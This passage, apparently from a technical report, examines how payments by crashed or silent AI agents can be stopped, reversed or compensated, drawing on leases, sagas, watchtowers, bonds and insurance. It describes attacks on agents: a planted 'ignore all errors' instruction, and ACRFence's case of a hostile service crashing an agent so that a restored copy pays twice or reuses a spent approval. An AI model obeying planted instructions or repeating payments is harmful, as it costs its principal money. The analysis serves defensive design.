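Deochake tested this with agents built on a small OpenAI model. After the parent stopped, five workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds of the trial and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In a group of 49 agents on four levels, stopping the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, and those at the bottom lost access as quickly as those near the top. Another agent followed a planted instruction to ignore all errors and keep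 going, but the service refused all ten of its attempts.

Lost heartbeats can make services refuse legitimate requests. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, services refused 0.15 percent of these requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11 percent when the limit was ten seconds. Every default requires a choice about how long to wait before treating silence as failure. Somebody also has to notice that the parent is misbehaving and stop it. A thief who steals the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and a service whose clock runs slow accepts old ones for longer.

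RevGuard, a hackathon project described on HackQuest, applies the idea to wallet permissions that one agent passes to the next. It addresses the problem that an agent in the middle of the chain can refuse to pass on a withdrawal of permission. A sub-agent's authority ends at the earliest of three times: when its permission expires, when its last heartbeat expires, or when a withdrawal of permission takes effect on the blockchain. If someone keeps the withdrawal off the blockchain, the missing heartbeat ends the permission anyway. The developers report that no permission outlasted the limit in 21 tests against four types of attacker.

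### Work already under way

When an agent's permission expires, requests it has already made may still be carried out because they no longer need that permission. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has put a job in a queue and made a reservation with a provider. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process end, a remote worker can still pick up the queued job and turn the reservation into a binding order.

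In Zhu and Wang's solution, the operator first retires the old authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Then every system that can make an order final installs a fence, which refuses anything that still relies on the retired authority. In their tests, a late order went through both times the operator only cancelled the task, and the one time it retired the authority without a fence. With the fence, the system refused the same order both times. The tests ran on a single local system with simulated providers, so they show how the mechanism works but not whether real banks or booking systems would support it.

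An order that a provider accepted before the fence was in place may still go through, and the provider has to account for it. For the ceiling to remain valid, the wallet therefore has to subtract each payment from the agent's limit when it accepts the payment. If it waits until the payment settles, an agent could submit twenty payments of 500 dollars before the wallet had counted any of them.

An agent can also sign a payment during its lease that isn't submitted until after the lease ends. An agent paying through x402 signs an expiry date along with the amount, and it could choose a date next week even if its lease lasts only ten minutes. To prevent this, the wallet would have to refuse to sign anything that expires after the lease does, or check the lease again when the payment arrives.

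Cutting off every sub-agent can also do harm, because one of them may be working for two principals. If the first principal's authority ends, stopping that sub-agent would interrupt the second principal's job. Leaving it running could let it carry out the first principal's order without valid authority. Zhu and Wang let a task continue only if the second principal's permission is enough on its own to cover it and the system formally moves the task to that permission.

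They also don't accept elapsed time alone as proof that an agent has lost its power. An expiry counts only if the clock is trustworthy, the limits on clock error and delay are explicit, and the expiry covers any work the agent delegated. If a provider can't supply the evidence, the result stays "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. In that case, a principal shouldn't rely on the 600-dollar ceiling to limit what the provider can still collect.

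### Timers that cancel a trader's orders

Cryptocurrency exchanges already offer a version of this default to trading programs. A program that has crashed can't cancel its orders to buy and sell, and other traders may trade against them after the market has moved. On Kraken, a program can start a countdown that cancels all of the account's orders unless the program keeps resetting it. Kraken recommends a 60-second countdown, reset every 15 to 30 seconds. BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* describes almost the same function, and its example resets the countdown every 15 seconds.

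According to *Dead man's switch*, Kraken's guide for its futures exchange, the timeout is longer than the interval between resets so that a short network fault doesn't cancel orders. A program that resets the timer every 15 seconds can miss two resets in a row and keep its orders if the next one arrives on time.

These timers cancel orders but don't take away the program's right to trade. A program that resumes after a two-minute pause can immediately place new orders based on old prices. On Kraken's main exchange, the timer also stays off after it runs out until the program sets it again, so a program that fails to reset it trades without protection. A lease with a numbered token would also stop the late orders.

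A more basic objection is that cancelling orders can increase risk. Traders often hedge, which means pairing one trade with another that gains when the first loses. Suppose an agent buys ten tokens for 100 dollars each and, as a hedge, places an order to sell futures contracts on ten tokens. The agent then crashes, and the timer cancels the futures order before anyone accepts it. If the price falls by 20 percent, the principal loses 200 dollars, which the gain on the futures would have roughly offset. The timer would also cancel any standing order the agent had placed to sell the tokens if the price fell below 90 dollars.

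Leaving the orders in place isn't always better, since an unattended order can go through at a price that no longer makes sense. The trader could keep protective orders in a separate account without a timer, because Kraken's timer covers one account. A more precise rule would end the agent's right to take on new risk but keep orders that the principal marked as protective, each with its own expiry. Neither approach helps if the agent crashed before it placed the second half of the hedge. Someone else whose authority didn't expire with the agent's then has to place that order or sell the tokens.

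## Have another process finish or reverse the task

Under this default, another process takes over from the failed agent and either finishes the job or undoes it. The trader's agent crashed before hedging its ten tokens, and ending its authority doesn't hedge them. A refund is similarly limited, because it repays the price of a flight but doesn't make up for the meeting the traveller missed.

Having another process finish the task is most worthwhile when most of the work is already done. Suppose the worker in the running example finishes the job but crashes before delivering it, so that neither a refund nor a payment can make up the loss. If a recovery process finds the file on the worker's machine and delivers it, each side gains the $400 it expected. Together they are $1,400 better off than after a refund, so it is worth spending up to that amount to recover the file.

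If the worker crashes halfway, another 300 dollars of work will finish a job worth 1,400 dollars. Even if a replacement has to start again, the 600 dollars it costs is less than the job is worth. In general, finishing is better when the value of the completed job, minus the remaining cost, exceeds what the parties could get back by cancelling. If the client needed the work for a meeting that has already taken place, finishing it may gain nothing, and the recovery process should cancel whatever it can.

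The escrow also has to let a replacement take over the job, which ERC-8183 doesn't.

### A trip that fails at the third booking

The standard method for reversing a half-finished task comes from databases. Long transactions can keep shorter ones waiting for the same data, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, split a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and let other users' transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or *compensating* transactions run "to amend a partial execution".

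In two-phase commit, the hotel has to keep a room free until the coordinator announces a decision. In a saga, the hotel confirms the room at once, and the agent cancels it later if the rest of the trip falls through. Nobody has to wait for a crashed coordinator, but the principal may briefly have a hotel room and no flight.

Suppose an agent books a trip in three steps. Each step has a compensating action, chosen before the agent starts.

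| Step | Price | Compensating action | Cancellation fee |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1. Book the flight | $500 | Cancel the flight | $50 |
| 2. Book the hotel | $300 | Cancel the room | $0 |
| 3. Rent a car | $200 | Cancel the car | $0 |

The agent books the flight and the hotel, but the rental company has no cars. The recovery process cancels the hotel room first and then the flight. It doesn't need to cancel a car, because the agent never rented one. The principal gets back 750 of the 800 dollars already spent.

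The process undoes the most recent step first because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight, cancelling the flight first might void the discount while the principal still had the room.

The recovery process needs a record that survives the crash so that it can identify what to cancel. The agent, or the software around it, should record each step before attempting it and add the confirmation number afterwards. If the agent crashes between booking a hotel room and saving the number, the record will show that the booking was started but not whether it went through. The recovery process then has to check with the hotel. If the record contained only completed steps, the process would miss the booking and the principal would pay for the room.

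Cancelling doesn't restore things exactly as they were. The hotel may have turned away another guest while the agent held the room, and if cancellation is free, the hotel bears that loss.

One failed step also doesn't always justify cancelling the others. If a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel, Microsoft advises developers to offer a different hotel before cancelling the flights. In the table's example, suppose another company has a car for 260 dollars. Cancelling would return 750 dollars, so renting the more expensive car is better if the trip is worth more than 1,010 dollars to the principal. A fixed list of cancellations doesn't allow for that comparison, which is one reason to involve a language model in the recovery.

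### SagaLLM

A conventional booking program follows the same steps every time, so its developer can write a compensating action for each. An agent often chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write recovery code for every path it might take. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) addresses this by having a language model plan the whole task before the agent buys anything.

One example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. The user approves a plan, and the system turns it into five bookings, each paired with a step that cancels it. If a booking fails, the system cancels those already made and sends an error report to the planner. The planner revises the affected part of the trip and asks the user to approve it again.

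The system also records, outside the model, what each step did and which other steps depend on it. Separate checking agents compare new plans with that record, because a model in a long conversation can lose track of facts it was given earlier.

Chang and Geng demonstrated the problem in March 2025 by giving scheduling puzzles to four models. In one puzzle, a driver called Pat has to collect two wedding guests from an airport and bring them back by three o'clock for photographs. At one o'clock, an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had Pat leave for the airport just after one, although under the existing plan Pat had arrived there at 12:40. An agent that made this mistake while fixing a disrupted trip could buy a second ticket for a flight it had already booked.

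The experiments are weak evidence that SagaLLM recovers real transactions. They compare individual schedules, give no success rates, and involve no actual bookings. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly. They fault the schedule from OpenAI's o1 model for being cautious and imprecise, but it also got everyone to the photographs on time.

### Taking recovery away from the model

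*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) objects that SagaLLM still leaves too much of the recovery to a language model. The model writes the code that carries out the plan, chooses how to cancel each booking, and works out which details the cancellation needs. If it invents a confirmation number, the cancellation could fail and the principal could still have to pay for the room.

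They also found that a surprise can make the planner repeatedly cancel good work and start again. In one run without limits on time or cost, SagaLLM replanned ten times and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

The RAC system places an ordinary program between the agent and its tools, which are the outside functions the agent can call, such as one that books a flight.

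1. The program logs each call as pending before making it, and as completed or failed afterwards.
2. If a call fails for a reason that may be temporary, the program waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't work, the program asks a language model for an alternative tool.
4. If there is no working alternative, the program goes back through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed call.
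5. The agent receives a summary of what happened and carries on from there.

Developers can declare which tool reverses which, either in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. If they haven't, RAC uses a language model to find the compensating action.

#### How well it worked

Perera and colleagues first tested RAC on simulated customer service. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded 100 percent of the time and RAC 99 percent, but the benchmark also counts a safe handoff to a human as a success. RAC finished 99 percent of the tasks itself, and SagaLLM only 2 percent. For a principal whose flight leaves in an hour, this difference matters more than the official score. RAC used more computing, about 176,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

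They then added failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent prompted to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Schedule jobs when machines break down briefly | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs when machines break down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights when the third always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

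The last task is the closest to the failed trip, because the agent has to cancel the first two flights. RAC did worst on this task. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs. On the permanent breakdowns, the plain agent went from no successes to three with the stronger model, which removed RAC's advantage.

In most of these tests, RAC relied on a language model to choose the compensating actions, although it was built largely to avoid that. A version with hand-written pairs did equally well on the two machine tasks, but Perera and colleagues report no result for it on the flights, where one would have been most informative. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the comparison is partly with their own reconstruction. The failures they describe were in the tools, and the program that kept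 the log stayed up, whereas a real crash could take down both that program and the agent.

#### Actions with no known reverse

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no lasting effect. Perera and colleagues defend this because actions such as printing a line of text have no reverse, and raising an error every time one is missing would stop agents from doing ordinary work. But a tool that sends money may also have no reverse, and RAC would then leave the payment out of the rollback without warning. For tools that can spend money, requiring either a declared reverse or a person's approval beforehand would be safer.

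The published rollback procedure also stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. If the hotel's system is down when RAC tries to cancel the room, the flight stays booked too. Continuing down the list would recover more money here, but could do harm when one cancellation depends on another.

Research on agents rarely deals with rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found some rollback mechanism in only 27. None reported how often an agent recovered from corrupted records or what the recovery cost. The survey isn't a complete count of the field, but it deliberately searched for work on rollback, so the true share may be even lower.

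### Putting the remedy in the permission

SagaLLM keeps its compensating actions in the plan, and RAC finds them through a log on the agent's side. Neither helps much once the agent hands part of the job to another company's agent. In the rental case from Bhatia and Neuman, the letting agency's agent never saw the tenant's plan and received only a permission, in the form of a digital token.

Bhatia and Neuman therefore want each permission with real-world effects to include a compensating action, set when the permission is issued. A permission to place a 300-dollar hold on a card would also authorise releasing it and include instructions for doing so. An agent at another company could then undo the hold even if the first agent was no longer available. They note that the main token formats have no place for such instructions.

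One objection is that undoing a step is the planner's concern and has nothing to do with permissions. Bhatia and Neuman reply that a token which lets its holder incur a cost should also let the holder remedy it. That seems right for holds and reservations. But many permission tokens work without contacting a central service, so you can't easily tell every agent holding one that the job has been cancelled. If the agents find out at different times, one may release a hold while another is still relying on it. Bhatia and Neuman also leave open who is legally responsible when one company issued the remedy and another caused the failure.

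#### Could cheap reversals make developers careless?

Bhatia and Neuman worry that a reliable undo would encourage mistakes. Users dislike confirming every step, and a developer who knows the system will quietly reverse errors may let the agent guess more often. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because somebody else bears the consequences.

Suppose that asking the user to confirm cuts an agent's wrong bookings from ten in a hundred to two, and that each wrong booking costs $50 to cancel. If the agent doesn't ask, the principal pays an extra $400 in cancellation fees per hundred bookings, while the developer can advertise an agent that interrupts less.

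One proposed remedy is for every reversal to permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that made it necessary, much as airlines record near misses. The penalty could backfire if agents learn to avoid it by leaving their mistakes uncorrected. To prevent this, it would have to depend on the error rather than the decision to correct it, which is hard when the reversal is the only sign of an error.

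Bhatia and Neuman present all this as a hypothesis and have no measurements from working systems. They still favour building the reversals, and point out that researchers dispute the size of the effect even for seatbelts and better brakes.

### Watchtowers

A replacement agent with full access to the principal's money can make new mistakes, and one run by a stranger could steal the money. A watchtower avoids both dangers because it can do only one thing for the absent party.

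The best-known watchtowers protect payment channels, such as those of Bitcoin's Lightning network. Two parties lock money in a channel and then pay each other by signing new balances, which they keep private. They need the blockchain only to open and close the channel, so they can make thousands of small payments without paying a fee for each one.

One party to a payment channel can cheat by closing it with an old balance. Suppose a channel between a client's agent and a supplier holds 1,000 dollars. The supplier's share was 700 dollars until it returned 300 for a cancelled order, which left it with 400. If the supplier publishes the old balance, it can claim 700 again. The channel's rules make it wait before collecting, for example for a day, and during that time the agent can publish a penalty transaction that takes the entire 1,000 dollars. If the agent has crashed, the supplier keeps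 the extra 300.

To prevent this, the agent prepares and signs the penalty transaction as soon as a balance goes out of date, and leaves a copy with a watchtower. The agent can encrypt the copy so the watchtower can read it only after the old balance appears on the blockchain. The watchtower can't redirect the money, because any change would invalidate the signature. The worst it can do is fail to act, and the agent can guard against that by giving copies to several watchtowers.

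The agent has to send the watchtower a new penalty transaction after every payment. If it crashes just before sending one, the supplier can publish the balance that the last payment replaced without penalty. A watchtower also works only when the right response is known in advance. It can penalize the supplier for publishing an old balance, but it can't finish the 1,000-dollar job or decide whether to rent the more expensive car.

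Something similar could work for the hotel room. The agent could leave a signed cancellation with an outside service, which would send it if the car rental failed and the agent didn't respond by six o'clock. The service couldn't book anything or spend money, but this would work only if the hotel accepted a cancellation from someone other than the guest.

### What Lobstar Wilde forgot

The simplest way to replace a crashed agent is to restart it. Lobstar Wilde's loss in February 2026 came from such a restart. Nik Pash, who tells the story under the name pashpashpash, woke up to find that the agent's heartbeat hadn't updated for more than six hours.

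A single malformed message in the agent's conversation had caused the failure. It contained a tool name longer than the 200 characters the model's provider allowed, so the provider rejected every request that included the conversation, and the agent couldn't load its session.

When a conversation grew too long, the software prompted the agent to save important facts to disk so they wouldn't be lost when the conversation was shortened. But saving and shortening both needed a working call to the model, and those calls were failing. Pash tried to shorten the conversation by hand, got the same error, and started a new session.

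The agent's files survived on disk, and Pash told the new session to read the old conversations as well. It relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not what it owned. A stranger had created the token in the agent's name and given the agent five percent of the supply. The agent had never written this down because it had only come across the balance in passing.

In the new session, the agent therefore mistook its whole balance for its latest $300 purchase and gave away tokens worth roughly $450,000. Pash reports no loss from the six hours of silence, and the agent lost the tokens after it seemed to have recovered.

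MEXC's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000 worth of all* (2026) values the tokens at about 250,000 dollars, not 450,000, and reports that the recipient got only about 40,000 for them because there were too few buyers. It also mentions speculation that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread some data and sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation is more convincing because Pash had access to the agent's records, but much the same precautions would apply if the agent had misread a number.

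The first precaution is to read the ledger before acting. At Pash's valuation, 300 dollars should have bought about 35,000 tokens. If the agent had checked its balance before the purchase as well as after, the difference would have shown how many it had just bought. It could learn what it used to do from the old conversations, but only the wallet had a reliable record of what it owned now.

Even if the agent had skipped this check, a wallet limit of 500 dollars per transfer would have blocked the gift, whatever the agent believed about its balance. Pash had put 50,000 dollars into the wallet, but the stranger's tokens were worth nine times that. A principal's deposit therefore doesn't reliably limit the loss when anyone can send more to the same wallet.

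### Restored agents that pay twice

Saving the whole conversation would have prevented Lobstar Wilde's mistake, but it creates a different risk. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, and restore the latest one after a crash. The restored agent has no record of anything it did after that checkpoint, including any payments it made.

An ordinary program that isn't sure whether a payment went through sends it again with the same reference number, and the bank ignores the repeat. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a language model writes the request. In one example, an agent makes up a reference number and sends 500 dollars to Bob. It then contacts a service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the payment, and the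 agent pays again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, so Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total. He can repeat the attack each time the agent contacts his service again.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank. All ten restored agents paid twice, while ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. The test used only one model, so the rate may be lower for others. But models can word a request differently even at settings meant to make them repeatable, and none of the 12 frameworks the researchers surveyed guaranteed that an action would take effect exactly once. The numbered leases that stop an agent that resumes late don't prevent duplicate payments here, because a restored agent may well hold a current lease.

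A restore can also bring back a used approval. In another test, an agent got a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data and deleted it. The tester then restored the agent to its state just after it got the approval and told it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion went through in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals. A service that accepts an approval to pay 1,000 dollars needs the same kind of list.

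ACRFence, the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose, would record every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the record. If the agent tried to repeat a payment, it would get the original receipt. If it tried to pay a different recipient, the system would block the request until someone explicitly confirmed that this was a new course of action. The researchers haven't built the system yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be deceived.

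Simple payments may not need a second model. The wallet could derive the reference number from the order, so that every attempt to pay order 4471 has the same number however the agent phrases it. The order number has to exist before the checkpoint, or the restored agent will create a second order. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out more general, computer-checked rules for how an agent should resume, measures five frameworks against them, and supplies a repair for the part of the framework that saves and loads checkpoints.

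For the interrupted trip, a careful recovery would go in this order.

1. The wallet cancels the old agent's lease, so that it can't interfere if it wakes up.
2. The recovery process reads the current balance and recent payments from the wallet.
3. It compares them with the log and asks the airline, the hotel and the rental company about any step still marked as pending.
4. It finishes or cancels what remains, using the original reference numbers.

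If the log shows the hotel as pending and the hotel confirms the booking, the process can start looking for a car without paying for a second room. But if the agent also emailed a tour guide to promise that the principal would come, that promise is in neither the wallet nor the log, and the process has to search the agent's messages to find it.

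## Make the party that goes silent pay

A refund doesn't make up for the time the money was locked up. Suppose a worker accepts the 1,000-dollar job and vanishes, and the escrow refunds the client ten days later. The client has gone ten days without its money and may have turned other workers away, while the worker has lost nothing. Under this default, a party that can hold up others by going silent first deposits a *bond*. If it doesn't act in time, the bond goes to whoever had to wait.

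The strongest argument for bonds is that walking away harms other people, so anyone who can walk away should pay for that option. House buyers already do this when they put down earnest money. A bond that a party forfeits by going silent is also easy to enforce, since the escrow contract only has to check whether the party acted before the deadline.

The size of the bond depends on which losses it should cover. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, ten days' use of 1,000 dollars is worth about 2.74 dollars. A bond that size would not cover the 400 dollars the client expected to gain from the job, which are lost if it's now too late to hire someone else. *ERC-8210* (2026), a proposed Ethereum standard, gives the example of an agent that pays 10,000 dollars for a data analysis and never receives it. The escrow refunds the price, but whatever depended on the analysis may be lost. The proposal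 would let a worker lock up its own money as a guarantee for a particular job, with a set procedure for claims. As of July 2026, the editors of Ethereum's standards had not yet accepted it into their collection.

### The sore loser attack

In a swap between blockchains, either side can gain by walking away. In the swap described earlier, the agent locks 1,000 dollars for 48 hours, the dealer locks tokens for 24 hours, and the agent then reveals a secret that releases both. Suppose the tokens rise to 1,100 dollars after the agent locks its money. The dealer would lose 100 dollars by going ahead, so it never locks the tokens, and the agent has to wait 48 hours for its refund. If the dealer does lock the tokens and they then fall to 900 dollars, the agent can withhold the secret, and the dealer has to wait until the 24-hour lock ends to get its tokens back.

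Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, call this a *sore loser attack*. Nobody steals anything, and from outside the attack looks the same as a crash. In ordinary finance, a party pays a premium for the right to back out of a trade. Xue and Herlihy attach a similar premium to each escrow. If the other side collects the asset, the party that deposited the premium gets it back. If the escrow times out, the asset's owner gets both the asset and the premium.

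A contract on one blockchain can't check what happened on the other. Suppose each side deposits a 10-dollar premium and the agent never reveals the secret. The contract holding the agent's dollars can detect only that the dealer didn't collect them, so it pays the dealer's premium to the agent. The other contract pays the agent's premium to the dealer. The two payments cancel out, so the dealer gets no compensation for waiting.

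Xue and Herlihy solve this by making the agent deposit both amounts, a total of 20 dollars. They suggest allowing about 12 hours for each step, which gives the following timetable.

1. By hour 12, the agent deposits its 20-dollar premium on the dealer's blockchain.
2. By hour 24, the dealer deposits its 10-dollar premium on the agent's blockchain.
3. By hour 36, the agent locks the 1,000 dollars.
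4. By hour 48, the dealer locks the tokens.
5. By hour 60, the agent reveals the secret, collects the tokens and recovers its 20 dollars.
6. By hour 72, the dealer uses the secret to collect the 1,000 dollars and recovers its 10 dollars.

If the dealer stops after the third step, the agent recovers its 1,000 dollars and gets the dealer's 10. It gets its own premium back as well, because the dealer never locked any tokens. If the agent stops after the fourth step, the dealer receives 20 dollars and loses 10, which leaves it 10 dollars ahead for the wait.

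The agent still takes a risk at the start. If the dealer disappears after the first step, the agent's 20 dollars stay locked until hour 48 and the agent gets no compensation. Xue and Herlihy accept that they can't remove this risk, because someone always has to deposit first, so they can only make the first deposit small.

#### Small premiums that protect larger ones

For a large swap, the premium itself may be more than anyone wants to leave exposed. If each side is exchanging 1,000,000 dollars' worth of assets and the premium rate is 1 percent, the agent has to deposit 20,000 dollars. Xue and Herlihy therefore protect the premiums with smaller premiums, and those with smaller ones still. If *A* and *B* are the values of the two assets, 1/*P* is the premium rate and *r* is the number of rounds, the first two deposits are

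(*rA* + *B*)/*P*ʳ and *A*/*P*ʳ.

| Rounds of premiums | Larger first deposit | Smaller first deposit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $100 |
| 3 | $4 | $1 |

With three rounds, the swap starts with deposits of 4 dollars and 1 dollar, which protect deposits of 300 and 100 dollars. Those protect the deposits of 20,000 and 10,000 dollars, which in turn protect the two assets worth a million dollars each. Extra rounds require more transactions but don't lengthen the time a premium is at risk.

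#### When someone else caused the delay

Premiums can also pass along a chain of agents. In the ticket sale that Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira studied, Alice buys tickets from Bob and sells them to Carol. If Bob never puts the tickets in escrow, Alice can't hand them over and forfeits a premium to Carol. Xue and Herlihy make Bob's premium large enough to reimburse Alice.

The drawback is that each premium may have to cover several others. If every party in a group trades with every other, the largest premiums grow exponentially with the size of the group, although rounds of smaller premiums can reduce this to steady growth. An auction is simpler because the auctioneer deposits just one premium per bidder. If the auctioneer crashes before declaring a winner, every bidder gets back its bid plus a premium.

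Xue and Herlihy checked the two-party version and some three-party ones with a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of moves. Their guarantees assume that messages arrive within a known time. An honest agent that is offline for longer still loses its premium.

### Quick Swap and 4-Swap

Two later designs change what a party pays for. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (Mazumdar, 2022) proposes Quick Swap, in which a party can back out for free if it does so openly and in time, and pays only if it goes silent.

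Suppose it costs the agent *Q*, say 10 dollars, to have its 1,000 dollars locked for the full 48 hours. The dealer first deposits *Q*. The agent then locks the 1,000 dollars and a deposit of 1.5*Q*, or 15 dollars, and finally the dealer locks the tokens. Each side also has a cancellation secret. When the agent reveals its secret, it gets back its 15 dollars and the dealer can unlock the tokens at once. When the dealer reveals its secret, it gets back its 10 dollars and the agent can unlock the 1,000 dollars.

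If the dealer goes silent before locking the tokens, the agent gets the dealer's 10 dollars. If the agent goes silent after both sides have locked their assets, the dealer gets the agent's 15 dollars but may lose its own 10. The dealer is then at least 5 dollars ahead, which covers its cost because its tokens are locked for only half as long.

A crashed agent can't cancel, so it pays the same penalty as one that meant to cause trouble. To avoid this, its principal could store the cancellation secret and the necessary signing key on a separate machine, and run a program there that cancels if the agent stops responding.

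Quick Swap needs eight transactions, compared with four for a plain swap, because each side locks and recovers its deposit separately from the assets. *4-Swap* (Singh and Mandal, 2025) brings the number back to four by putting each side's asset in the same transaction as the other side's deposit. Both parties sign these transactions in advance, and each then publishes the one that locks the other's asset.

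1. The agent publishes the transaction that locks the dealer's tokens and the agent's deposit.
2. The dealer publishes the transaction that locks the agent's 1,000 dollars and the dealer's deposit.
3. The agent uses the secret to collect the tokens and its own deposit.
4. The dealer uses the revealed secret to collect the dollars and its own deposit.

The saving comes with a severe penalty. After the first step, the dealer has a limited time either to publish the second transaction or to take an early refund. If it does neither, the agent can collect the tokens without having locked its dollars. Singh and Mandal treat this as a deterrent against quitting, but a dealer whose server fails during that time also loses 1,000 dollars' worth of tokens rather than 10 dollars.

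The table compares the three designs for the same swap. The amounts for 4-Swap are examples, because Singh and Mandal require only that the agent's deposit be the larger.

| | Xue and Herlihy | Quick Swap | 4-Swap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's deposit | $20 | $15 | $20 |
| Dealer's deposit | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Dealer goes silent once the first asset is locked | Agent gains $10 | Agent gains $10 | Dealer can lose all its tokens |
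| Agent goes silent once both assets are locked | Dealer gains $10 | Dealer gains at least $5 | Dealer gains $10 |
| Transactions in a completed swap | 6 | 8 | 4 |

4-Swap also requires each side to add a deposit against bribery. A party might pay the blockchain's operators to delay the other side's claim while it publishes a refund for itself. If it does, the secrets in the conflicting transactions let the operators take everything in the escrow. A restored agent that has no record of its own claim could publish such a refund by accident.

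Quick Swap seems the best of the three for agents that may crash, despite the extra transaction fees. Its penalties stay close to the cost of the delay, and a backup program can avoid them by cancelling.

### Insuring money an agent needs in advance

A swap premium compensates for delay, but some agents need the client's money before anyone can check their work. In an example from ERC-8183, a client hires an agent to exchange 10,000 dollars' worth of tokens for a 20-dollar fee. The escrow protects the fee but not the 10,000 dollars. Requiring the agent to post a 10,000-dollar bond would protect the client, but an agent with that much spare money might not need the job.

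In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose insurance instead. Their Agentic Risk Standard keeps the fee in escrow and treats the client's capital separately. An underwriter may promise to repay the capital if the job fails, in return for a premium from the client. The underwriter can also require collateral from the worker, which works like a bond.

In their example, a client named Andy has an assistant agent that hires a worker agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee.

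1. Both sides sign an agreement that sets the task, the deadlines and what counts as success. The fee goes into escrow.
2. The worker asks an underwriter to cover the 10 dollars.
3. The underwriter agrees, charges Andy 20 cents and asks the worker for 1 dollar of collateral.
4. Andy pays the premium and the worker locks its dollar.
5. The assistant approves the release of the 10 dollars, and either Andy or the underwriter must approve it too.
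6. The worker makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt, which an evaluator checks.

If the exchange goes wrong in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays Andy's loss up to the policy limit, and the worker's collateral reduces the underwriter's cost. If the worker refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel the job or sign a statement accepting the whole risk.

The policy would protect against an agent that vanishes only if it covered failure to deliver by a set time. The payment also depends on a verdict from the evaluator. Since the standard leaves deadlines to each agreement, the parties should specify what happens if the evaluator never gives a verdict.

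#### The simulation

Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs. The amounts at stake varied widely, with a median of about 55 dollars, and an average of 15 percent of jobs would fail. For each job, the underwriter estimated the chance of failure, *p̂*, and required a share *s* of the capital *M* as collateral. The share rose steeply as *p̂* increased. The insurance premium was

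*p̂* × (1 − *s*) × *M* × (1 + λ),

where λ is the *loading*, an extra charge for costs and profit. For a 100-dollar job with a 20 percent chance of failure and 40 dollars of collateral, the premium would be 12 dollars without a loading and 15 dollars with a loading of 0.25.

Each simulated client estimated the risk from 100 past jobs and chose insurance if its expected loss exceeded the premium. Workers almost always agreed to post a small amount of collateral, but refused nine times out of ten if the underwriter wanted the full amount. After a refusal, half the clients went ahead uninsured and the others cancelled.

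With no loading, clients chose insurance for 44.6 percent of jobs, and their losses fell by 61 percent compared with a market without insurance. With a loading of 1, which doubles the premium, they chose it for 12.6 percent of jobs, and their losses fell by 24 percent. The underwriter lost 1,412 dollars with no loading, but made 3,419 dollars with a loading of 0.1 and 9,431 dollars with a loading of 0.6.

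Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter can't survive without a loading. This is plausible because a company that only breaks even on claims can't pay its staff or absorb a run of bad luck. But this loss is weak evidence for their conclusion. With no loading and accurate estimates, premiums equal expected payouts, so a loss of this size could easily be chance.

The effect of poor estimates is clearer. When the underwriter missed most of the risk, clients' losses fell by as much as 91 percent. An underwriter that missed all of it charged nothing, so clients chose insurance for 82 percent of jobs, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of 67,483 dollars. A real company in that position would have stopped paying claims, so clients should be wary of an insurer with a very low price.

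The figures for clients' losses also leave out the premiums they paid, so the real benefit was smaller than 61 percent. In the tests of different loadings, failures fell by between 12 and 23 percent, mostly because workers refused to post collateral and clients cancelled the riskier jobs. But the researchers assumed how often workers would refuse, so the simulation can't show whether real workers would behave this way. They also give about 19 percent as the largest reduction in failures under different estimation errors, but report reductions of 40 to 42 percent for underwriters that overestimated the risk.

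### Reserving the guarantee before making the offer

A guarantor also must not promise the same money twice. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol, the operator repays buyers if a seller can't afford the refunds it owes. Mohammadkhani and colleagues limit this risk by holding back part of each seller's income, delaying some payouts, and capping the sales each seller can have open to refunds.

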